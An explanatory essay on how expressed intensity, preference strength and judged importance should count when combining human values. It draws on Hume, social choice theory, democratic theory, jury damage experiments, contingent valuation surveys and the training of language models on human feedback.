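# Strength of feeling as a signal in learning and combining human values

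## Strong feeling, strong preference and judged importance

People differ in what they want and in how much they want it. Any procedure that combines many people's wishes into one decision must either take the strength of those wishes into account or ignore it. Elections ignore it, since a furious voter and an indifferent one each get one ballot. Markets respond to it, because people who want something more will pay more for it if they have the money. Juries that set damages, companies that rank social media posts and companies that train chatbots on people's reactions face the same choice.

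A system that learns from people could give more weight to stronger reactions or to what people consider important after reflection. The choice matters because people don't always react most strongly to what they think is most important. Three terms help describe the difference. *Expressed intensity* is how strongly a person shows a reaction, for instance by shouting, posting an angry emoji or giving the lowest possible rating. *Preference strength* is how much better a person finds one option than another, and is usually measured by what the person would give up to get the better one. *Judged importance* is how much a person says a matter counts after thinking about it.

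A tenant in a block of flats lives next to a dog that barks in the evenings. She has complained about it on the stairs, in the building's group chat and twice to the landlord in capital letters, but when the dog's owner proposes that they split the cost of a trainer, she won't put in ten euros. Her expressed intensity is high and her preference is weak. She also rents the parking space nearest the entrance. She has never mentioned it and would outbid most of the building to keep it, but she laughs at the idea that parking is what matters in the house. Here her preference is strong and the judged importance is low. When asked what does matter, she thinks for a moment and says flatly that the fire doors no longer close properly. A landlord who counted complaints would deal with the dog, one who auctioned off improvements would hear about parking, and only one who asked tenants to stop and think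 would learn about the doors.

### Hume on violent and strong passions

The philosopher David Hume observed in *Of the causes of the violent passions*, a section of the second book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that passions do not move the will in proportion to their violence, meaning the disturbance they cause in the person who has them. Once a passion has become "a settled principle of action", everything else in the mind gives way to it, and without resistance it causes little noticeable agitation. Hume therefore distinguished a calm passion from a weak one, and a violent passion from a strong one. His strong passion is close to preference strength as defined above, since both show in what a person does.

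Hume held that the violence of a passion depends largely on the situation of its object. The same good causes a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote. Opposition, uncertainty, partial concealment and the knowledge that a thing is forbidden also make a passion more violent. Hume also held that calm and violent passions alike grow and shrink with the good or evil in view, so a display of feeling carries some information about stakes as well as circumstances. If two people are in the same situation, the more agitated one may well have more to lose. The inference goes wrong when one of them faces the loss tomorrow and the other in ten years.

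Hume also observed that anyone who wants to push a man into acting will usually do better to work on his violent passions than on his calm ones. He described politicians who hold back news to make their listeners more anxious before hearing it. A system that gives weight to agitation gives people a reason to stir it up in themselves or others.

Calm passions are harder to observe. Hume wrote that they are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling", and that people easily mistake them for conclusions of reason. This also makes judged importance hard to separate from feeling. When the tenant calls the fire doors the most important matter in the building, a Humean would say that she is expressing a calm desire for safety, and that reason alone did not put the doors at the top of her list. Reflection can still change her ranking, because a passion that rests on a false belief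 gives way once the person sees the mistake. If she learned that the doors closed perfectly well, her concern would go away. But for Hume, reflection cannot rank ends without relying on feeling.

### How far intensity, importance and certainty go together

Hume offered no measurements, but psychologists have since looked for them under the heading of *attitude strength*, the study of what separates opinions that last and affect behaviour from opinions that do neither. Krosnick (1993), in *Attitude Strength*, listed candidate measures, including extremity, certainty, importance, knowledge, intensity and interest, and asked whether they reflect one property or several related ones. Some of them correlate, but no single underlying strength accounts for them all. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argued that attitude strength is only an umbrella term for separate outcomes with different causes and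 psychological processes. If they are right, we can't assume that a system that has measured one of these properties has measured the rest.

The survey evidence also bears on whether strong feeling marks a firm opinion. In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) tested pollsters' long-held assumption that people with strong convictions give the same answer however an interviewer words the question. They used 27 experiments within American telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. A random half of the respondents heard one version of a question, and the other half heard a version with different wording, order or context. Interviewers then asked everyone a follow-up question about intensity (how strong their feelings on the issue were), importance (how much the issue counted when they decided how to vote in congressional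 elections) or certainty (how sure they were or how easily their opinion could change).

The first test on abortion seemed to show that question order has less effect on people who are certain of their views. Fewer people supported legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children if the interviewer had just asked about a pregnancy with a serious defect in the baby. This shifted answers by 10 percentage points among respondents who were certain of their views and by 28 points among those who found the issue difficult. Three repetitions did not reproduce this gap. The shifts were 15 points for certain respondents and 18 for those who found the issue difficult, then 8 and 12, then 25 and 22. Across all the experiments, neither intensity nor importance nor certainty identified the people whose answers depended on the form of the question.

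Self-rated strength can still be informative despite this result. Krosnick and Schuman cite earlier studies in which intense and important attitudes resisted persuasion better than others. They also measured intensity by what people told an interviewer, which is a milder expression of feeling than a protest or an angry post. But the result undercuts the argument that intensity deserves weight because people who feel strongly have a fixed preference, which the question simply records.

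### Why economists left intensity out

Even if someone could measure the strength of one person's preferences well, combining the preferences of different people would raise another problem, which economists worked on for much of the twentieth century.

*Ordinal* information about a person's preferences is the order in which they rank the options. *Cardinal* information also includes how much they prefer one option to another. If a person scores a seaside holiday 10, the mountains 9 and staying at home 1, the ordinal content is only the order, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 would convey it equally well. The cardinal content also includes the fact that the step from home to the mountains is eight times the step from the mountains to the sea. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) sets out the distinction formally. Two utility functions $u$ and $v$, which assign numbers to options,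 carry the same ordinal information if some strictly increasing transformation turns one into the other. They carry the same cardinal information if $v = au + b$ with $a$ positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. The zero point and the size of a degree are conventions, but the ratio between two temperature differences is the same on both scales.

An *interpersonal comparison* is a claim that one person gains or loses more than another from the same decision. Cardinal information is not enough to support such a claim. Each person's scale has its own $a$, so a gap of 8 on one person's scale may be larger or smaller than a gap of 2 on another's. Comparing gaps between people requires a common unit for all the scales.

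The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) denied that economics could compare how much different people value something. He was criticizing a popular argument for redistribution, which held that people value an additional pound less as their income rises, so a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and moving it from the first to the second raises total utility. The premise is about successive pounds held by one person, but the conclusion compares two people, and Robbins thought no observation could justify that step. He called the argument "entirely unwarranted by any doctrine of scientific economics", while conceding that most English economists accepted it. His claim was about what economics could establish as a science. Colander's *What Was “It” that Robbins Was Defining?* points out that Robbins thought applied policy should and must include value judgments, a part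 of his message that later economists lost.

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow excluded how much people care from the theory of voting. He held that nobody can measure utility in a way that would help welfare economics, so he treated a ranking as a complete description of a person's wishes. He wanted rankings to express what people value on reflection, including standards of fairness, and not just tastes about their own consumption.

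He then proved that no acceptable rule exists for three or more options. An acceptable rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society, put $x$ above $y$ whenever everybody does, order $x$ and $y$ based only on how people rank those two, and not make one person a dictator. Majority voting fails the consistency condition because three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A.

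The last requirement, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, also rules out indirect evidence of intensity. Arrow illustrates it with the points system that clubs use, which gives 4 points for a first place down to 1 for a fourth. Two voters rank the candidates $x, y, z, w$ and a third ranks them $z, w, x, y$, so $x$ beats $z$ by 10 points to 8. If $y$, whom every voter placed below $x$, is removed and the rest are scored with 3, 2 and 1, $x$ and $z$ tie at 7. Candidate $x$ had led because the first two voters put $y$ between $x$ and $z$, which widened the gap in points on their ballots. Arrow thought this result absurd, but the wider gap could also be read as a rough estimate of preference strength, which his condition forbids using.

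Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, showed in 1970 that cardinal information does not by itself avoid Arrow's result. Suppose a person's utility for $x$ exceeds that for $y$ by 5. If the unit is arbitrary, the gap could equally be written as 0.1 or 5,000. Comparing it with the same person's gaps between other options would show its relative size, but under the independence condition the social ranking of $x$ and $y$ can't depend on other options. The only usable information left is the sign of the gap, which shows which option the person prefers but not by how much, so Arrow's result still holds.

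Baccelli explains that if people's differences in utility can be measured in a common unit, adding up everyone's utilities satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers worked out which rules each kind of comparison makes available. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, credit them with tracing the impossibility to the assumption that utilities are purely ordinal and can't be compared between people. The lack of comparability contributes more to the impossibility than the ordinality does. A rule that favours whichever option leaves the worst-off person best off also escapes Arrow's result, and it compares how well off people are without using any information about how strongly they prefer one thing to another.

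Many voting theorists prefer to avoid Arrow's impossibility result by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives instead of comparing utilities between people, though Baccelli argues that this still allows some interpersonal comparisons. Comparing utilities also doesn't settle every question of fairness. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, shows that even rules with full access to comparable utilities cannot take a range of distributional issues into account.

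### Sixty small gains and forty larger losses

Suppose a town of 100 people votes on a policy that would give 60 of them 1 unit of utility each and take 3 units from each of the other 40. Under majority rule, the policy passes 60 to 40. If the town instead added up gains and losses, it would reject the policy, because the total is 60 × 1 − 40 × 3 = −60. The political scientist Robert Dahl treated this conflict between a mild majority and an intense minority as a central problem for democracy.

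The second verdict depends on the units being the same for everyone. If one unit on the losers' scale equals half a unit on the winners' scale, the losses come to 60 and the policy breaks even. If it equals less than half, the policy passes. Majority rule doesn't require a conversion rate, which is an advantage when nobody knows the rate.

The result also depends on people reporting honestly. If the sixty learn that the town adds up the reported numbers, and each writes down 3 instead of 1, the total becomes 180 − 120 = +60 and the policy passes, though nobody's interests have changed. The sum is also the same whether the losers' 3 stands for how much they would pay to stop the policy, how important they judge it to be, or how loudly they protested at the meeting, so someone has to decide which of these the number should measure before adding anything up.

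### Training language models on human feedback

A language model learns to produce text by predicting the next word in a large body of writing. That alone doesn't make it a good assistant, so developers add a stage of training on human feedback, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe step by step in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score any answer, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts how often people choose one option over another into a difference in score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model estimates what the people judging the answers want if they all want the same thing,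 but if they disagree, it merges their views into one scale, and the developers have in effect adopted a voting rule, whether or not they meant to. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask how the judgments people express relate to their actual preferences. In its basic form, the process records only ordinal information, meaning which answer someone prefers but not how strongly, so a person who finds an answer slightly better phrased and a person who thinks the alternative could get a patient killed give the same response.

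## Intense minorities and indifferent majorities in democratic theory

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl examined mild majorities that outvote intense minorities. He sorted political disagreements by how many people stand on each side and how much they care. When nearly everyone wants the same thing, or when most people on both sides care only a little, majority rule works and the losers accept the result. When two large camps both care intensely, no voting rule will satisfy them. Dahl's example was the American Civil War, which he traced to intense disagreement between North and South over whether slavery could spread to the western lands. In the remaining case, most people slightly prefer one policy and a sizeable minority strongly prefers the other. Majority rule gives a clear answer here, but even its supporters may find that answer intolerable, and Dahl remarked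 that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation".

### Why Dahl thought no rule could solve it

Dahl disagreed with the common American view that the constitution protects intense minorities. The Senate gives every state two seats whatever its population, which helps minorities concentrated in small states whether or not they feel strongly, but doesn't help an intense minority scattered across the country. Judicial review lets courts strike down laws, but judges don't measure how strongly anyone feels, and Dahl thought a lasting national majority would eventually get its way because its presidents appoint the judges. More generally, a rule that lets any minority block a decision also lets an indifferent minority block a majority that cares a great deal. Dahl concluded that "no solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules", as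 quoted from the book in Wikisum's *Dahl*, an archived set of graduate students' notes.

Dahl thought the values most citizens share protect minorities by ruling out the worst policies before anyone votes. Within those limits, organized groups bargain while most people pay little attention, a system he called "minorities rule". Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, argued that Dahl had moved from describing this system to endorsing it. Dahl believed that poorer Americans were both less active in politics and more authoritarian, so he feared that drawing them in could weaken democracy, which made their apathy useful. But a majority may be quiet because it is content or because its members have given up on being heard. If they have given up, the majority that Dahl treats as indifferent may care more than its silence suggests.

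### The dinner party and the raft

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin with two couples who are having coffee after dinner and could play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music or chat. Three of the four people have mild preferences. The fourth, Mr. Smith, is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon and badly wants to chat. It seems obvious that he should have his way, since the others would lose little and he would join in anything else grudgingly.

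Kendall and Carey did not think this settled the matter for a country. They rejected the view that intense preferences deserve to win just because they are intense. They were concerned about cooperation, because a government that ignores strong feelings becomes unstable and loses help it needs to carry out its policies. Each side therefore has to anticipate how the other will react to losing, which is why they doubted that polls measure intensity in a useful way. A respondent who ticks "strongly disagree" reports a feeling, but a politician needs to know whether that person will grumble, stop cooperating or take up arms. Kendall and Carey also distinguished what people wish from what they do. A man who has just been paid may want more than anything to disappear and start a new life, but still go home to his family out of duty.

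If cooperation is the only reason to count intensity, though, people who can make trouble get more weight than people who can't. Kendall and Carey gave the American system an A+ on the Civil War because it had warned each side what the other would do. The intense minority was defending slavery, and the enslaved people, who had the most at stake, had no votes and little freedom to withhold cooperation.

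In *Majority Rule Revisited* (1972), Carey considered people's stakes in a decision rather than the strength of their feelings. In his example, five shipwrecked men on a raft must choose whether to sail north or south. If they are equally knowledgeable and have the same amount to lose, one vote each seems fair. But if one is 75 and in very poor health and another is 21, Carey asks whether the younger man's vote should count for more. He argued that equal votes have a secure moral basis only when a decision affects everyone equally, which real policies almost never do. The 21-year-old has more years to lose however calm he is, so unequal stakes don't automatically justify giving weight to displays of feeling.

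### Costly action and candidates who want votes

Intense minorities often win even when no special rule favors them. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill 2022) explains this without assuming that politicians are corrupt or voters ignorant. It models an election with three voters and two candidates, where the candidates care only about votes. Voters 1 and 2 prefer one policy and voter 3 prefers the other. The candidates know this, but they don't know how much each voter cares. A mild voter gains 1 from getting the preferred policy, and an intense voter gains, say, 6.

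Voters also have other reasons to like or dislike a candidate, which Hill's numerical example represents with a random number between −10 and 10. When the candidates offer different policies, an intense voter chooses the one with the preferred policy with probability (6 + 10)/20 = 0.8, and a mild voter with probability (1 + 10)/20 = 0.55. Suppose only voter 3 is intense. A candidate who sides with voter 3, against a rival who sides with the majority, can expect 0.8 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.7 of the three votes, because policy affects the intense voter's choice more than it affects the two mild voters' choices combined. In general, candidates do best to side with the minority voter when that voter's intensity is at least as large as the other two voters' intensities combined.

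The candidates can't find out by asking, because a mild voter could exaggerate without giving anything up. Hill's voters show intensity by sacrificing time or money, for example by donating, volunteering or attending meetings. If a quarter of voters are intense, a sacrifice of 0.5625 is enough to keep the mild ones from pretending. A mild voter 3 who made it would get the policy only if both majority voters were mild and took no action, which has a probability of 0.75² = 0.5625, so the expected gain would only equal the sacrifice. An intense voter 3 who makes the same sacrifice can expect a net gain of 6 × 0.5625 − 0.5625, or about 2.8. Intense majority voters also make the sacrifice, to make sure of keeping the policy they would otherwise probably get.

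Hill argues that this can make the electorate as a whole better off. With these numbers, the minority gets its policy in about 14% of elections. Each time, voter 3 gains 6 and the other two lose 1 each, for an average net gain of 0.56 per election. Costly action lowers the three voters' combined welfare by an average of 0.42, so total welfare rises by 0.14. At an intensity of 5, the gain and the loss would cancel out, and below that the electorate would be better off without the signalling. The majority is worse off either way, because it sometimes loses the policy and its intense members have to take costly action to defend it.

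The welfare calculation requires a unit of intensity that is the same for every voter, but Hill defines intensity as how much a voter cares about one policy relative to other political considerations. Two voters might both score 6, one because the wrong policy would ruin her and the other because nothing else in politics interests him. Candidates who only want votes can ignore this difference, but anyone adding up welfare has to account for it.

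Hill offers two American cases as evidence in *Politicians Side with Intense Minorities*, a chapter of his book *Frustrated Majorities* (2022). In the early 2000s, majorities supported federal funding for research with embryonic stem cells, but policy stayed restrictive for most of the decade. After the mass shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, large majorities supported new firearm regulation, but Congress passed none. Hill finds that an intense minority appears to have used costly action to communicate its opposition. The gun case also has a simpler explanation. In April 2013, 54 of 100 senators voted for wider background checks, but the proposal needed 60 votes. Intensity may explain why some senators voted no, but their votes were enough to block the proposal only because of the 60-vote requirement.

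Goidel, Davis and Gaddie (2023), reviewing *Frustrated Majorities*, make a similar point about institutions. They also doubt that candidates know what voters want, since politicians often misjudge public opinion and may infer it from the same emails and visits that are supposed to reveal intensity. They ask how to compare the effort of sending an email with that of making a donation, and what to conclude about people who lack the time or money for either. A candidate who judges intensity by such actions would mistake these people for indifferent voters. A company could misread its quieter customers in the same way when others campaign, as ChatGPT users did under the hashtag #keep4o to keep an older model.

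Hill replied that candidates would side with a sufficiently intense minority even if they knew everyone's position and intensity. He conceded that if the minority shows its intensity in a way that harms other people, as when a protest turns violent, it must gain more from the policy for total welfare to rise. On inequality, he argues in the article that giving up $1,000 is a much smaller sacrifice for a billionaire than for someone living paycheck to paycheck, so the billionaire has to give more to send the same signal. This works if candidates adjust for wealth. They have no reason not to in the model, where donations give them only information, but real candidates also spend the money.

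In *The Healing Constitution* (2020), the legal scholar Stephen Maurer extends the idea of costly signals to legislatures, challenging Dahl's claim that procedural rules can't help. Politicians have good reason to exaggerate their outrage, so Maurer suggests watching what they will endure. In a government shutdown both parties suffer, and the less passionate one should give in first. Holding out could therefore reveal intensity, but it also depends on how much pain each side can bear, and shutdowns hurt people who took no part in the dispute.

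Elections can also favour intense minorities too much. Drutman, in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, describes a paradox from the political scientists Rae and Daudt. There are 100 voters and three issues, and on each issue a different group of 20 disagrees with the other 80. If each group votes only on its own issue, a party that promises all three what they want gets 60 votes, though 80% of voters oppose each of its policies. Suppose, as an illustration, that each minority's policy gives its own members 3 each and costs everyone else 1. Each minority member gains 3 and loses 2 from the whole package, so they vote for it. But the total gains are 3 × 20 × 3 = 180 and the total losses are 3 × 80 × 1 = 240, so a rule that added up everyone's gains and losses would reject the package.

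### Is a strong preference a strong claim?

Utilitarians hold that the best policy is the one that produces the most total welfare, so a loss of 3 counts three times as much as a loss of 1, whoever bears it. The economist John Harsanyi supported this in 1955 with a thought experiment about choosing impartially. In the earlier town vote example, someone with an equal chance of being any resident would expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and would reject the policy. A more practical argument is that someone in the mild majority today may be in the intense minority next year, so everyone can benefit by giving way on small matters and getting their way on large ones. This argument is weaker when the same people have to give way every time.

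In "Preference and Urgency" (1975), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon questioned whether strength of preference is the right thing to count. He described a man who wants to build a monument to his god so much that he would forgo a decent diet to do it. Scanlon argued that the man still has a weaker claim to help with the monument than he would have to help with getting enough to eat, even if both required the same sacrifice from others. How *urgent* a claim is depends on the kind of interest at stake, such as health, and the person's own tastes don't decide it. Scanlon suggested that this standard could be understood as one that people with different values could accept when justifying decisions to one another.

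Better measurement wouldn't remove this objection. The man isn't exaggerating, and he would easily pass a test that required sacrifice. He may also have reflected for years and still judge the monument more important than his diet. Even if his expressed intensity, preference strength and judged importance are all high, they don't determine what other people owe him.

Expensive tastes raise a related problem. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) imagined a man, Louis, who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste, such as for plovers' eggs or old claret, and then needs more money than his neighbours to be equally satisfied. A society that aimed at equal satisfaction would have to give him extra money. One that maximized total satisfaction might give him less, because the money for a bottle of claret could buy beer for several people who enjoy it. But if Louis also trained himself to be miserable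 without claret, maximizing the total could mean giving him more, and he would have gained a claim on the others by changing his own wants.

Other people stop wanting what they can't get, or stop noticing that they lack it. Philosophers call the result *adaptive preferences*. Amartya Sen cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one in forty of the widows did, although the widows were badly deprived. A procedure that relied on such reports would send help to the men. Measuring strength of feeling by what people will sacrifice wouldn't correct the mistake, because a woman who has learned to expect nothing won't march to demand a clinic.

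The most practical utilitarian reply is that public bodies rarely know how much anyone stands to gain. Almost everyone suffers badly from hunger, so a rule that puts food before monuments will usually do more good than trying to assess each person's passion. Institutions that rewarded cultivated tastes would also encourage people to cultivate more of them. Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism counts the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, which could give the widows' health its proper weight. But information may not undo a lifetime of low expectations, and someone else then has to estimate what the widows would want. Utilitarians who measure welfare by pleasure and pain can avoid that step, because they count the pain of an illness even if the patient doesn't complain.

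With these replies, the two views agree in most practical cases, but they still disagree when everybody knows that the man will be worse off without his monument than without decent food. A consistent utilitarian would help him build it, and could object that Scanlon's standard lets the neighbours rank his diet above his religion. Scanlon could answer that the man is free to spend his own share on the monument, and that the question is only what he may ask of others.

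### Giving everyone's scores the same spread

One compromise keeps the information in each person's scores but doesn't try to find out who cares more overall. Suppose Ann scores two options 10 and 0, and Ben scores them 0 and 3. The raw sums favour Ann's option by 10 to 3. *Range normalization* sets each person's lowest score to 0 and highest to 1:

$$u' = \frac{u - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

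Ann's scores become 1 and 0, Ben's become 0 and 1, and the options tie. *Variance normalization* subtracts each person's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Ann's scores become 1 and −1, Ben's become −1 and 1, and the options tie again. With only two options, both methods give each person with a preference one equal vote, so Dahl's mild majority wins again.

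With more options the two methods can differ. If Cara scores five options 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and Dan scores them 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0, range normalization turns both people's gap of 10 into a gap of 1. Variance normalization gives Cara a gap of 2.5 and Dan one of about 2.0, because Dan's scores are more spread out. In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend equal variance as a way to give everyone an equal say when nothing is known about how their scales compare. They apply the same method to weighing moral theories against each other when a person is unsure which is right.

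In *Public Opinion, Political Representation, and Democratic Choice*, Zenz (2015) proposes something similar for politicians who have to balance public opinion against their own view of the common good. Votes, letters and standard polls give these politicians only ordinal information. Zenz would build each person's scale from many comparisons between pairs of policies, then use the average and spread of the values to put everyone on a common scale. He acknowledges that this requires not only measurement but also moral assumptions about which features of people's attitudes should count.

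Rescaling stops Ann from gaining by multiplying all her scores by 100. It also stops someone like Louis from dominating through intensity alone. But it treats an honest large score the same as an exaggerated one. If Ann and Ben really do measure their welfare in the same unit, choosing Ben's option gives up a gain of 10 for a gain of 3. Settling the tie with a coin toss loses 3.5 units on average compared with choosing Ann's option.

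The result can also depend on options that nobody wants. If there is a third option that Ann scores −90 and Ben scores 0, rescaling to equal ranges makes Ann's scores 1, 0.9 and 0, and Ben's 0, 1 and 0. Ben's option now wins by 1.9 to 1, because Ann's strong dislike of the third option shrinks the gap between her first two scores to 0.1. Whoever draws up the list of options could exploit this.

Rescaling loses less information about intensity if the scores cover several decisions together. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree on two issues. Winning the first is worth 10 to Ann and winning the second is worth 1, while winning either is worth 3 to Ben. Dividing by each person's total gives Ann weights of about 0.91 and 0.09 and Ben 0.5 on each. Ann wins the first issue and Ben wins the second, as they would with the raw scores. But if both issues are worth 10 to Ann and 3 to Ben, each person's weights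 are 0.5 and 0.5, and both issues end in a tie. Rescaled scores can show which issue matters more to Ann, but not that she has more at stake than Ben on both.

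## Jurors' outrage and the size of punitive damages

An American jury can order a company to pay *punitive damages*, which are added to compensation to punish the company and deter others. Each juror has to turn a feeling about what the company did into an amount of money. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages*, a summary of a 2002 book of jury experiments, describes two identical lawsuits against the car maker BMW in Alabama. The same judge heard both, but one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. The juries may have felt differently about BMW, or they may have turned similar feelings into different sums.

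### Agreement on outrage, disagreement on dollars

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, tried to separate these possibilities with 899 adults eligible for jury service. They wrote 28 short accounts of cases in which a product had injured someone and the manufacturer already had to pay compensation. In one, a child was badly hurt because a safety cap was faulty. Each participant read ten cases. In each case, one group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely the company should be punished, both on seven-point scales. A third group named a sum in dollars. The oil company Exxon paid for the research while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

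Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, report that ranking the cases by outrage and ranking them by median award gave a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. About 107 people had answered each question about each case. But when the researchers simulated juries of 12 by computer, the correlation between different juries' dollar awards was only 0.42.

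The ratings were much more consistent. Which case people were judging explained 29% of the variation in outrage ratings and 49% of the variation in punishment ratings, but only 6% of the variation in dollar awards. If $p$ is this share, a standard formula estimates how well the averages of two groups of $k$ people will agree:

$$r = \frac{kp}{1 + (k-1)p}$$

For juries of 12, this gives 0.43 for dollars, which is close to the simulated figure, and about 0.83 for outrage and 0.92 for punishment. Two juries would therefore usually agree on which of two companies deserved the harsher punishment, but could easily disagree about which should pay more.

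The three questions measure somewhat different things. In further experiments, people found a company's behaviour equally outrageous whether the harm was mild or severe, but they wanted more punishment and higher damages when it was severe. The company's size affected only the dollar awards, which makes sense because a sum that would ruin a small firm might hardly affect a large one. So some of the differences between awards and outrage reflect reasonable judgments about punishment, but they can't explain why people who read the same case named such different sums.

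### A scale without a reference point

Kahneman and colleagues base their explanation on research into how people judge sensations such as loudness. A rating scale has fixed, labelled ends, such as "not loud at all" and "very very loud". On a *magnitude scale*, people can use any number from zero upwards, and a tone that seems twice as loud should get twice the number. Experimenters usually fix the scale by assigning a number to one tone, called the *modulus*. Without a modulus, listeners still agree fairly well on the ratios between tones, but some use high numbers throughout and others low ones. Unless one of them is deaf, there is little reason to think that a listener who says 500 hears the tone as louder than one who says 50.

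Dollars are also a magnitude scale, but jurors get no modulus, which would be a reference case with a set dollar amount. Two jurors, Nora and Tom, could therefore agree exactly on how outrageous three cases are, while Tom awards ten times as much as Nora in each.

| Case | Outrage (both jurors) | Nora's award | Tom's award |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| B | 4 | $200,000 | $2 million |
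| C | 6 | $1 million | $10 million |

If Tom decides case B and Nora decides case C, the company in B pays twice as much as the company in C, although both jurors think C is worse. If a court averages their awards, Tom's award makes up ten elevenths of the total in every case. But if a judge tells them that case B is worth $400,000, Nora can double her figures and Tom can divide his by five, and they will agree on $100,000 for A and $2 million for C.

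In the experimental data, people who gave higher awards on average also varied their awards more from case to case, with a correlation of 0.90, as one would expect if each person multiplied a shared judgment by a personal constant. Taking logarithms turns a constant multiple into a constant difference, which makes different people's awards easier to compare. Using logarithms raised the share of variation explained by the case from 6% to 42%, and replacing each person's awards with their rank order raised it to 51%.

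Tom's larger awards might still reflect a more severe attitude than Nora's. Kahneman and colleagues looked for signs of such differences and found no significant link between the size of people's awards and their demographic characteristics, or how much weight they said they gave to malice or harm. They acknowledge that they can't say how much of the difference between people is arbitrary. Still, giving everyone's scores the same spread would probably lose little information here, since jurors have nothing personal at stake and use the dollar scale so differently.

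One reform would let jurors describe in words how severe the punishment should be and have a judge convert their answer into dollars. This would put every case on the same scale, but the judge would then decide how many dollars a given degree of outrage is worth.

### Judging one case or two

A common scale doesn't help if people's outrage depends on what they compare a case with. Kahneman and his collaborators gave 114 people the case of the child and the safety cap, a case of business fraud, or both. In these cases, the child's family had already received $500,000 in compensation and the fraud victim $10 million. People who saw only one case awarded a median of $2 million in punitive damages for the child's injury and $5 million for the fraud. Among those who saw both, 75% awarded more for the injury, and the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud.

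Kahneman and colleagues argue that people implicitly compare a fraud with other frauds and an injury with other injuries, so a large fraud seems outrageous until they consider it alongside a child's serious injury. The separate awards may also have followed the compensation figures, since people asked for a number tend to give one close to a number they have just seen. On either explanation, the separate awards did not show which case people would consider worse if they thought about both, and real juries also hear one case at a time.

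### What happened when jurors talked

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) tested whether discussion calms the angriest jurors and moves those who had picked an unusual number towards the others. More than 3,000 jury-eligible people took part in over 500 mock juries. They first gave their own judgments and then discussed the case to reach a joint verdict. Some juries had to agree on a sum in dollars and others on a rating of how severe the punishment should be.

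Discussion raised the dollar awards. Juries usually gave more than the median of what their members had wanted beforehand, which the researchers call a *severity shift*. In 27% of juries, the award matched or exceeded the highest sum any member had named before the discussion. The researchers attribute the shift to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants $10 million can say that a big company won't notice $1 million, but it is harder to explain why a company that has hurt someone should pay less.

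Discussion also made the awards less predictable. Averaging several people's answers normally reduces the influence of any one unusual number. But if juries move towards their highest members, the award depends heavily on whether the jury includes someone who favors an unusually large amount. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the 2002 book, Feigenson lists this increase in both the size and the variability of awards among the main findings of some twenty experiments.

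On the rating scale, juries whose members favoured severe punishment became more severe after discussion, and juries whose members favoured mild punishment became milder.

These were mock juries, and no company had to pay. They also had no other cases to compare with their own, so the experiment doesn't show that every kind of reflection makes people more extreme. But it does count against treating a group's view as more considered just because the group has discussed it, since jurors can talk for an hour about how angry they are without learning anything about what a million dollars means.

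### Paying to save birds

Surveys about public goods also ask people to express their feelings in dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes *contingent valuation*, a survey method for estimating what people would pay for things they value just because they exist, such as a remote wilderness or a rare species. Governments can use the results to decide how much a polluter owes. In these surveys, the sum is supposed to measure how strong a person's preference is. If it does, people should generally offer more to save more birds.

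*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) tested this in a study that Exxon funded after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The researchers asked people in shopping malls what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, or 4 cents per bird in the first group and about a twentieth of a cent in the last. Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass the test easily.

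The averages leave out 29% of the 1,205 questionnaires, mostly ones where people gave no figure or answered zero in protest, for instance because they thought the oil companies should pay. Other ways of cleaning the data did not substantially change the result. Kahneman and colleagues also cite similar findings. Residents of four western states offered only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one. British respondents offered 29% more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries. In a laboratory study, saving ten times as many lives made no difference to what people offered.

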